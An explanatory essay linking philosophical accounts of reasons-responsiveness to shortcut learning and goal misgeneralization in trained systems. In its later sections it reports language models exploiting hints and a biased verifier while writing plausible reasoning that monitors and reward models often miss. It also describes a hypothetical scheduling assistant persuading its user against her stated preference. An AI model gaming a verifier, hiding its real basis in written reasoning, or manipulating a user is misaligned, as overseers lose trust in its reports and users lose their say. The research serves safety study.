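# Responding to Reasons or to Correlated Features in Machine Components

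## What it means for a machine component to respond to a reason

A decision process is reasons-responsive if it is disposed to recognise reasons and act on them across a range of situations. Philosophers developed the idea to explain why an ordinary adult is responsible for her actions and someone acting under hypnosis is not. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) later used it to set out the conditions under which people would stay in control of autonomous weapons and cars.

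Many such machines contain learned components, such as an image classifier, a language model, or a trained policy, which is a program that turns what the machine senses into actions. Nobody writes the rule that a learned component follows. Instead, training adjusts the component until its outputs are right on a set of examples, and several different rules can give the right outputs on the same examples. One rule may use the fact that makes the output right, while another uses a feature that is usually correlated with that fact. A component that relies on the correlated feature will still get most cases right, and it is not obvious whether it responds to the reason for its output.

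### A braking component

In an invented example, a car has a component whose only job is to decide from camera images whether to brake. Its developers trained it on recordings from a busy town centre, where people who stepped into the road nearly always did so at marked crossings, and crossings were seldom empty. The component learned to match what a careful driver did in those recordings. It almost never makes a mistake on new recordings from the same streets, but it does this by using the white stripes on the road.

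The reason-giving fact, meaning a fact that counts for or against an action, is that a person is in the road. The crossing markings are a correlated feature, a property of the input that usually accompanies the reason-giving fact but is not that fact. In the town centre, the two almost always occur together. But a component that brakes in response to the markings does nothing when a child runs into a country lane with no crossing nearby, and it brakes at an empty crossing. Machine-learning researchers call a rule like this a shortcut.

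The stripes at a crossing give a driver some reason to slow down and look, because they mark where people cross. But the reason to stop is the person in the way, and that reason is just as strong if the paint is missing.

### Reasons that favour an action and reasons that move someone to it

"Reason" can mean a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an action, or a motivating reason, which is the consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who is thinking of taxing sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be a normative reason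 for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

A normative reason can be present without motivating anyone. The person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not anything in the car detects them. Some philosophers hold that only facts available to a person can determine what that person ought to do. On this view, a householder is not to blame if flipping a light switch sets off a freak flash that burns the neighbour. The restriction makes little difference to the braking case, since the person is in plain view of the camera.

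Explanatory reasons are different again. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he supposes, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so what explains the killing is his belief that she has. A machine's behaviour always has an explanatory reason. For example, the brakes came on because a striped pattern pushed some internal value over a threshold. Showing that the stripes were the component's reason for braking takes a further argument. The corrupt Chancellor sees something to be said for enriching her husband, but nothing in the braking example suggests that the component takes stripes to count in favour of anything. The two cases are alike only in that the right thing happens and the reason that makes it right plays no part in bringing it about.

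### Guidance control

The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (1998) give the most developed account of responding to reasons in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They wanted to know what kind of control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. They call this guidance control, and a person can have it without having been able to do something else. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) imagines turning his car to the right without knowing that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn it another way. He still guides the car to the right, but he would not be guiding it if a seizure had thrown his arms across the wheel.

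What counts, then, is the process that actually produced the action. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, and Fischer adds that by "mechanism" he means little more than "way". In the formulation of Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a person has guidance control of an action exactly when it comes from a mechanism that is both the person's own and moderately reasons-responsive. Moderate responsiveness has two parts:

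- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible scenarios in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises the reason. Taken together, these scenarios form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons recognised must be moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such scenario the person also does otherwise, and does so for that reason.

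Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, describe receptivity more simply as the capacity to "see" the reasons there are. The standard for seeing reasons is deliberately stricter than the standard for acting on them. It requires a whole pattern of seeing reasons, while acting on a reason in a single scenario is enough to meet the standard for acting.

To test for both parts, one holds the mechanism fixed and changes the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism (the view that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine what they do) shows why one should hold only the mechanism fixed, not the whole situation. In its example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, and a benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, will make him continue if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked for some guitar,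 Zappa would have a good reason to switch but couldn't, because the demon would step in. But the demon has not actually intervened, and without the demon, Zappa's own deliberation would respond to Hendrix's request.

This carries over to machines fairly well. If a safety driver brakes whenever the component misses someone, the car will stop for people on country lanes too. But that is no evidence about the component, just as the demon's vigilance is no evidence about Zappa's musical judgement. To learn about the component, we have to remove the driver, at least in imagination, and change the scene.

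Carolina Sartorio has argued that the theory doesn't need mechanisms and that the actual causes of an action are enough, provided they include absences, such as the absence of any request from Hendrix. On that approach, one would ask what caused this particular braking, and for the invented component the answer would begin with the stripes.

### How people fail the test

Todd and Tognazzini describe a case of failed receptivity. Someone pays $50 for a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. She would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless something explains this difference, her recognition of the first reason looks accidental, and she is not regularly receptive.

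Responding in more scenarios does not help if the pattern of responses is wrong. Michael McKenna, taking up a point of Fischer and Ravizza's, considers a woman whose decision whether to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. Her pattern is just as perverse with three conditions as it would be with one. To check such patterns, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane, reasonable interviewer who hears which reasons the person would recognise and judges whether the pattern is in touch with reality.

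A clear failure of reactivity is a person with an irresistible urge, such as an addict who sees the reasons against taking the drug but could not act on any of them. The usual example is a phobia, which is less secure because someone with a phobia may still be weakly reactive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who accepts that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but whose fear makes it extremely hard for him to do so. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss Fred, an agoraphobe invented by their critic Alfred Mele. Fred has not left his house in ten years, even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run out if the house were on fire. Weak reactivity requires only one such scenario, so Fred is weakly reactive.

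Fischer and Ravizza defend the low bar by holding that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. They add that Fred's being responsible does not make him blameworthy. Many readers have still found the bar too low, and McKenna would raise it. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, instead make responsibility a matter of degree, depending on how far circumstances would have to change before the person reacted. In their example, Marcia is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport, though she would have left the flat for a million dollars. Thomas stays at home to watch a film he likes. Both are responsible, but Thomas is more responsible because he would presumably have got up for much less.

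A mechanism can respond to reasons without being the person's own. Fischer mentions the secret mind control in *The Manchurian Candidate*, where the victim may weigh reasons competently, but through a process that is not his own. On Fischer's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those effects. A braking component doesn't see itself this way, so if anyone owns the way it works, it is the people around it.

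The component that uses the stripes is reactive, since the brakes come on whenever its internal signal for "brake" appears. Its receptivity is in doubt, and the account gives a less definite verdict on that. Once told about the markings, the interviewer would understand the component's behaviour as a response to paint, but the interviewer was supposed to be checking whether the component recognises reasons.

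Todd and Tognazzini describe a similar case. Tony slaps a man to amuse a friend. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not this man's. Receptivity need not be perfect, so Tony's mechanism seems receptive enough, yet blaming him for the slap seems unfair. As one repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present, whatever he can recognise elsewhere. By that standard, the car's fine record at ten thousand crossings does not show whether its component could have registered *this* child on *this* lane. The component may also be more limited than Tony, who fails to recognise this kind of reason in only one man's case. It may never have registered a person at all, and its braking in the town centre would not reveal this.

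### From persons to systems of people and machines

Nobody proposes to blame the braking component. A standard meant for moral agents is still relevant to it because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their tracking condition, which borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, requires the whole decision-making system, operators and devices together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects.

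These conditions apply to the whole human-machine system, which might meet them even if one component is poor. But in the hypothetical car, the brakes can respond to a person in the road only through this component. The designers care about people, but if the component responds to stripes instead, their concern controls the brakes only where there happen to be stripes.

### The question

Suppose, then, that the component brakes whenever it should, but because of the markings. Has it responded to the reason?

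"Whenever it should" has to cover the situations the car actually meets, and the question remains even if the car never leaves the town centre and never hits anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human parallel. A man sees that a clock says five and leaves for his appointment. It is five, but the clock stopped some time ago. His belief is true and justified, yet several philosophers would deny that the fact guided him, because he was right only by luck. Dustin Locke disputes the general lesson, using the case of a driver who passes through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. Most philosophers agree that the driver does not know it is a barn, but Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn can still guide him as he drives towards it.

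As a sign of people, crosswalk stripes fall between a stopped clock and a working one. Their match with people is more than a momentary coincidence, because towns paint crossings where people cross. But the match depends on the town, and nothing in the component would maintain it elsewhere.

Whether the component responds to a reason depends on which of three standards a response must meet. *Varying with the fact* requires only that the output would be different if nobody were in the road, and would stay the same if the person were still there and other things changed. *Detecting the fact through its signs* also concerns how the component arrives at that output. Every detector relies on some effect or indicator, such as the outline of a body in an image, so anyone who says the component fails this standard has to explain why an outline is a sign of a person and a crossing is not. *Treating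 the fact as a reason* would require the component to take the person's presence as counting in favour of braking, much as an honest Chancellor takes the fall in obesity to count in favour of her tax. A component could be very good at detecting people without doing this, and whether a brake needs to do it is disputed.

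## How training leads a component to rely on a correlated feature

Training scores only a component's outputs, so a rule that uses the reason-giving fact and a rule that uses a correlated feature get the same score if their outputs match on every training example.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the situation in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training searches a family of functions and selects one by its score on the training data. Two functions can both score well on that data and still behave differently on later inputs. Which one training selects depends partly on chance, such as the random values a network starts from, and partly on the learner's inductive bias, the leanings its architecture and training method give it before any data come in.

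### The braking component in numbers

Suppose the developers of the braking component have 10,000 frames from the town centre. A person is in the road in 5,000 of them, and in 4,950 of those the person is at a crossing. Of the 5,000 frames with nobody in the road, 50 show a crossing.

A rule that uses only the markings misses the person in 50 frames and brakes at an empty crossing in another 50, an error rate of 1%. A rule that detects people perfectly makes no errors, so it scores better, but only because of those 100 frames. Both rules are correct on the other 9,900. More recordings from the same streets would contain about the same proportion of frames on which the rules differ.

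The 100 frames that the markings rule gets wrong might not be enough to make the network learn to detect people, because people are harder to detect than painted stripes. Stripes are large and bright and look much the same everywhere, while people can be far off or half hidden behind a parked van. If the best person-detecting rule that training has found so far misses 3% of the people and never brakes without cause, it makes 150 errors, compared with 100 for the markings rule. A large network can also get a perfect training score without learning to detect people in general, by using the markings for most frames and memorising the 100 exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) reports both patterns from the research it surveys. Models tend to learn the unwanted feature when the relevant one is noisier, and very large models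 may memorise the examples that the unwanted feature gets wrong.

Developers usually check a component on frames they kept out of training. If those frames come from the same streets, the markings rule again gets about 99% right. In a district where 30% of the people in the road are away from crossings, the rule misses 30% of them instead of 1%. If 5,000 of 10,000 frames show a person in the road, that is 1,500 missed people instead of 50. If empty crossings are as rare as before, overall accuracy drops only from 99% to 84.5%, which understates the danger.

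### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. An ordinary held-out test uses fresh data from the same source, so a shortcut passes it, while a rule that fits accidents of the training set fails.

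Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. It would have had to learn a different rule from the same pictures and labels.

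Animals also learn to rely on correlated features. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, which was enough to earn the reward. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart.

People chose shape as the correct basis for classifying the pictures of stars and moons; nothing in the pictures themselves makes it correct. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a program that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is irrelevant if the task is to classify a bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify it by habitat. They call a correlation spurious when it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and they say that a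 model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. On their account, even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) instead define shortcuts by where they fail. Showing that the braking component uses a shortcut in their sense would require finding streets where it goes wrong, while Steinmann and colleagues' definition would require only evidence of what the component uses and a view about what brakes are for.

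Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data sampling creates. The crossing example has both. Towns paint crossings where people cross, so some correlation would remain however carefully the developers sampled. But 99% of the people in the data are at crossings because the developers recorded in one busy town centre. Adding recordings from villages and country lanes would weaken the correlation but not remove it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, more data alone doesn't help much either, because even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

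### CoinRun

Unlike a classifier, which gives one output for each input, a trained policy acts over many steps, and if it has learned the wrong rule it can competently bring about the wrong result. This is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it as what happens when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. They count a model as having a capability if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

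*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of what a later version of the paper called "goal misgeneralization" in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and reward. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in the standard game it is always at the far right.

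Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, giving it only the pixels on the screen. They then tested it on new levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into it on the way.

In the ordinary game, an agent that aims to "reach the end" behaves the same as one that aims to "move right". To tell the two aims apart, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

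Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

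Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check when they replicated the experiment. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it was not earning that reward by looking for coins.

A small change to the training levels can greatly reduce an agent's reliance on the correlated feature. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the levels. As that share increased, the agents ran past the coin to the end less often. Shah and colleagues made an even milder change, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agents found coins anywhere.

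A few separating cases, in which the fact is present without the correlated feature or the feature without the fact, may not be enough. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Its training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it had the information needed to distinguish the two aims. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

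The researchers also knew which feature to vary. When researchers don't know this, someone still has to supply the information. Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, used a proprietary algorithm that explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, which were in effect getting the coin and getting to the right. A person could then choose between them by looking at a pair of pictures. With that one bit of human input and some further training, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent that pursued both hypotheses at once, without the human choice, collected 65.42%.

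### The agent that followed an expert

The researchers designed CoinRun's test levels to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe an unintended case. An agent in a three-dimensional simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost some for reaching a wrong one. During training, an expert bot was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could learn the order efficiently by following it. The bot would disappear partway through, and the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone.

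Then the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles, even though its input included the penalties it was collecting, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. A faulty reward doesn't explain this, because in training the agent earned reward only for its own correct visits.

For comparison, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a failure of capability, which is usually less harmful because an agent that acts incoherently scores around zero, while one that competently follows a bad guide can keep losing points. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to be selective about whom to follow.

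### Rare cases and training history

The coin experiment is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a model can generalize wrongly from its training. Since that experiment, researchers have learned more about when such failures are possible and what influences them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can return a policy that follows the correlated feature if separating cases are rare enough. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner can make the mouse miss a substantial amount of cheese, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training is allowed to stop. If α is no greater than ε, at least one policy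 that training could return goes to the corner in every new level. Similarly, the two rules in the braking example disagree on 1% of the frames, so a developer who accepts any rule that scores within 1% of perfect would accept the markings rule. The theorem shows only that training might return the wrong policy. How likely this is depends on which policies the learner tends to find, which the proof does not cover.

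Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, rather than maximising the average score over a fixed set of levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, for example, the adversary selects levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this kind of training is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find such a policy. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the adversary can build them, which it cannot do for a child on a country lane if the simulator has no country lanes.

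A later theoretical paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), states more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies which objects trained agents tend to favour. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of the same agents to reach a different one. For every pair of objects in a set of 24, they placed both in mazes 100 times and counted which the agent reached first. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

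Training history mattered too. Features of the first goal continued to have influence after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature's influence grew and interfered with learning anything else about the second goal. If braking components behave similarly, retraining on country lanes might leave the influence of the stripes partly in place, but a result about coloured shapes in small mazes is weak evidence that they do.

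It is also hard to predict which feature a network will rely on. Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a convolutional network to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it always went for the star, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young also used convolutional networks, but in their mazes the networks tended to follow shape over colour.

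### Reasoning shortcuts

One response to these failures is to give a system explicit concepts and rules, so that people can inspect its reasons. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is not enough. In the systems it discusses, a neural network looks at an image and sets a few named variables, and a fixed logical rule turns those variables into a decision. In a driving example, the variables include "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rule requires the car to stop if either is true.

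Training evaluates only the decision, not the variables. Since the rule treats the two variables alike, the network can turn on "red light" whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, leave "pedestrian" off, and still get every decision right. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system reaches correct answers through concepts that do not mean what their names suggest.

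The confusion does harm when the rule changes. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. When a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the network turns on "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the car proceeds under the new rule.

Unlike the component that uses stripes, this network does detect the pedestrian, and a pedestrian and a red light are both good reasons to stop. Its fault is that it doesn't distinguish between them, because the difference did not matter to any decision in training. As a result, the system would wrongly report that it stopped for a red light. The fault also undermines certain safety proofs. An engineer might validly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but she would learn nothing about pedestrians from the proof.

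Accuracy on data similar to the training data cannot reveal that a component relies on a correlated feature. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a reasoning shortcut is possible depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn and the training objective. Labelling the concepts the network is meant to learn would help, but such labels are usually missing.

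### Language models that reach answers through hints

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to make any shortcut visible. It need not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied cases in which a model gets its answer from a hint or a loophole and still writes a plausible derivation. They call this shortcut reasoning and produced it in three ways, which for mathematics problems worked as follows:

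- **Explicit hint.** A sentence before the problem states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such and such, and gives the correct answer.
- **Implicit hint.** The correct answer appears as the problem's index number. The model discovers the pattern during reinforcement learning, in which an automatic verifier rewards correct answers.
- **Biased verifier.** The verifier accepts correct answers but also accepts any number divisible by 5, and training rewards the model accordingly.

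Zhang and colleagues define shortcut reasoning as reasoning that succeeds only when the hint or loophole is present. For hints, they rerun the model without the hint. If the model was right with the hint and is wrong without it, the original reasoning counts as a shortcut. For the biased verifier, they regrade the same answer with a sound verifier. If only the biased verifier accepts the answer, the reasoning counts as a shortcut.

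This definition is workable, but it measures whether the model *needed* the hint. A model that copied the professor's answer counts as reasoning faithfully if it would have solved the problem anyway. It would not count as doing so under the accounts of responsibility in the previous section, which depend on the process that actually produced the action. The test for the biased verifier also puts a model in the shortcut class if it reaches 35 through an arithmetic mistake, even though the loophole played no part.

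Zhang and colleagues trained small models, with three to four billion parameters, with hints or a biased verifier. These models earned higher rewards than models trained without the flaw. In the implicit-hint setting, performance then fell when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading. The shortcuts were hard to detect from the written reasoning. When GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, read the reasoning to identify them, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 at best, was between 0.59 and 0.66 for mathematics and between 0.22 and 0.63 for coding problems. Models that took a shortcut tended to be confident almost from the start, and a method that measured how early a model settled on its final answer scored 0.73 to 0.95 for mathematics and 0.63 to 0.80 for coding.

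The results for reward models are more relevant to training, because developers use these models' scores to train other models. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Zhang and colleagues tested two highly ranked reward models on a mixture of faithful and shortcut answers. More of the answers they accepted were correct than were faithful, by 9.4 percentage points for mathematics and 7.15 for code. Further training on such scores could therefore strengthen the shortcut even without a biased verifier.

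### Using the wrong feature and pursuing the wrong aim

A classifier that uses the wrong feature, as the braking component does, has a receptivity problem, which better detection of the relevant fact would fix.

An agent that pursues the wrong aim may also fail by recognising a relevant fact without responding to it as a reason. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that schedules Alice's social life and learned to book restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant has the information that she would rather meet online, but it uses its knowledge of her to persuade her to go to the restaurant. Better detection would not fix this failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about a policy that plans using a model of the world and a learned measure of which outcomes are valuable. If the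 measure is wrong, improving the model can make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

The scheduler resembles the agoraphobe who accepts that he ought to go out and help but stays indoors. The comparison is loose, because the agoraphobe's fear opposes his judgement, while the scheduler has nothing similar pushing it towards the video call. The scheduler's case also gives some reason to doubt Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". An agent like the one in CoinRun reacts to monsters in level after level. If it also registers the coin, its response to monsters doesn't show that it could ever turn back for a coin.

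The scheduler is hypothetical, and the experiments do not establish whether real agents register cues such as the coin. The agent that followed the anti-expert received its penalties as input, but it may never have learned to use them, since following the partner had worked so well in training. Moving the coin to a new place does not reveal whether an agent fails to detect it or detects it and gives it no weight, because the agent would run past it in either case.

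## Whether varying with the reason is enough

Varying with the fact, which philosophers call tracking, is the least demanding of the three standards. It does not depend on what goes on inside a component. Nozick set out the idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce it with a tennis match. A viewer is watching the Wimbledon final and goes to the kitchen for coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because they would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

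Nozick's remedy was to add two conditions about what would happen. For a fact R and an output O, they become:

- **Absence condition.** If R were false, O would not occur.
- **Presence condition.** If R were true, O would occur.

The tennis viewer fails the absence condition. Nozick meant the presence condition to cover small variations on the actual situation, so it isn't trivial even when R is true and O has already occurred. If the person in the road had worn a different coat, or if it had started to rain, the car should still have braked. Nozick holds the method fixed in both conditions, much as Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed.

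Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the conditions to a soldier who uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system should report children if and only if they are there. They also require the system to respond to people's moral reasons. They accept that no real system is perfect and allow a reasonable threshold of reliability, which may vary with the purpose.

A component can be accurate without tracking, though the two are easy to confuse. On the 10,000 frames from the invented town centre, the component that uses crossing markings brakes in 99% of the frames with a person in the road and leaves the brakes off in 99% of the others. These figures resemble the two conditions, but they don't measure whether the conditions hold. In 4,950 of the frames, somebody is at a crossing. If nobody had been in the road, the stripes would still have been there and the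 component would still have braked, so the absence condition is false in all of these frames. The component does well on frames without people only because nearly all of them come from stretches of road without a crossing. In the remaining 50 frames with a person, it doesn't brake. So there is no frame in which the component brakes with a person in the road and would have left the brakes off without that person.

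### Three examples and their origins

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give three examples of failed tracking, and all three are less solid than they look.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that tells photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It gets new pictures right this way, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The paper introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the history of such stories, quotes Ribeiro and colleagues as saying that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people would notice. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all of their subjects worked out what was wrong, and their trust in the classifier dropped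 substantially. The experiment is good evidence about explanations, but it doesn't show that a classifier will pick up on snow when nobody has arranged for it to do so.

The events in the tank example may never have happened. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which they qualify with "allegedly", a system confused enemy and friendly tanks because most enemy tanks in its training pictures were under clouds and most friendly ones were under clear skies. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, but his version is about telling camouflaged tanks from empty forest, and he says it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the kind of photograph and whether the system relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None has been traced to a report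 of the experiment.

The essay's best guess is that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised in the early 1960s, at a talk about a network that detected tanks in photographs. By his own later account, he said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. There is no sign that anyone tested this. If the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and a colleague, as the essay suggests, Fredkin was probably wrong, because a report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

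Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that in the Falklands War of 1982 the British Navy's Goalkeeper system classed an incoming Exocet as friendly because allies normally used that type of missile, although Argentina had fired it. But the Navy did not have Goalkeeper, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship, in 1982. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, Britain placed its initial order for six in May 1984. In Hansard (1987), another minister still said that Goalkeeper would "enter service shortly".

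The story probably descends from the loss of HMS Sheffield, a destroyer that sank after an Exocet hit it. In Hansard (1983), the government stated that the ship's computers had functioned effectively and that allegations of a mistaken identification were "without foundation". The government had an interest in saying so, but an outsider reached a similar view. Rob MacLachlan, writing in RISKS Digest (1986), a forum on computer failures, explained that the ship carried a receiver that could sound an alarm for a small number of preset radar signals. He inferred that the Exocet's signal was not among them. On his account, the receiver's only relevant setting was this list of hostile signals, so it never classed the missile as friendly. The Navy's board of inquiry put much of the blame on the crew's failure to act on another ship's warning. It also listed the lack of any close-range defence system,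 which seems inconsistent with a story about Goalkeeper, a system of that kind.

None of this matters much if the examples are only meant to explain what tracking means, since an invented case would do that just as well. But the examples can't show that training produces shortcuts by accident, or how often it does. The medical studies described below are better evidence for that.

### The argument from tracking

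The examples support an argument that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't lay out in steps. One way to do so is:

1. A component responds to a reason only if its output varies with that reason across the relevant situations.
2. Some of the relevant situations separate the reason from the feature that the component uses.
3. In those situations, the output follows the feature and not the reason.
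4. So the component does not respond to the reason.

Premise 3 only defines a shortcut. Premise 2 is the most open to disagreement, because someone has to decide which situations are relevant. In the wolf example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for correct answers in "a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with green vegetation. For cars, they let the demand depend on the setting, and suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians might remain under human control if it had its own lane.

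A defender of the braking component could try the same move and promise that the car will never leave the town centre. This rules out the country lane, but the town centre has empty crossings of its own. It would rule those out only if every crossing in the town centre were always in use.

Premise 1 says that a component must vary with a reason in order to respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording suggests that tracking a reason is also enough, since they explain responsiveness as tracking. If that is right, a component whose output varies properly with the reason responds to it, whatever feature it uses. The conclusion about the braking component needs only premise 1, so someone could accept that conclusion and still doubt that tracking is enough.

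### Four ways a feature can accompany a reason

Whether the output would change if the reason were absent depends on why the feature accompanies the reason. There are at least four possibilities: the two coincide by chance, they share a cause, the reason causes the feature, or a law of nature connects them.

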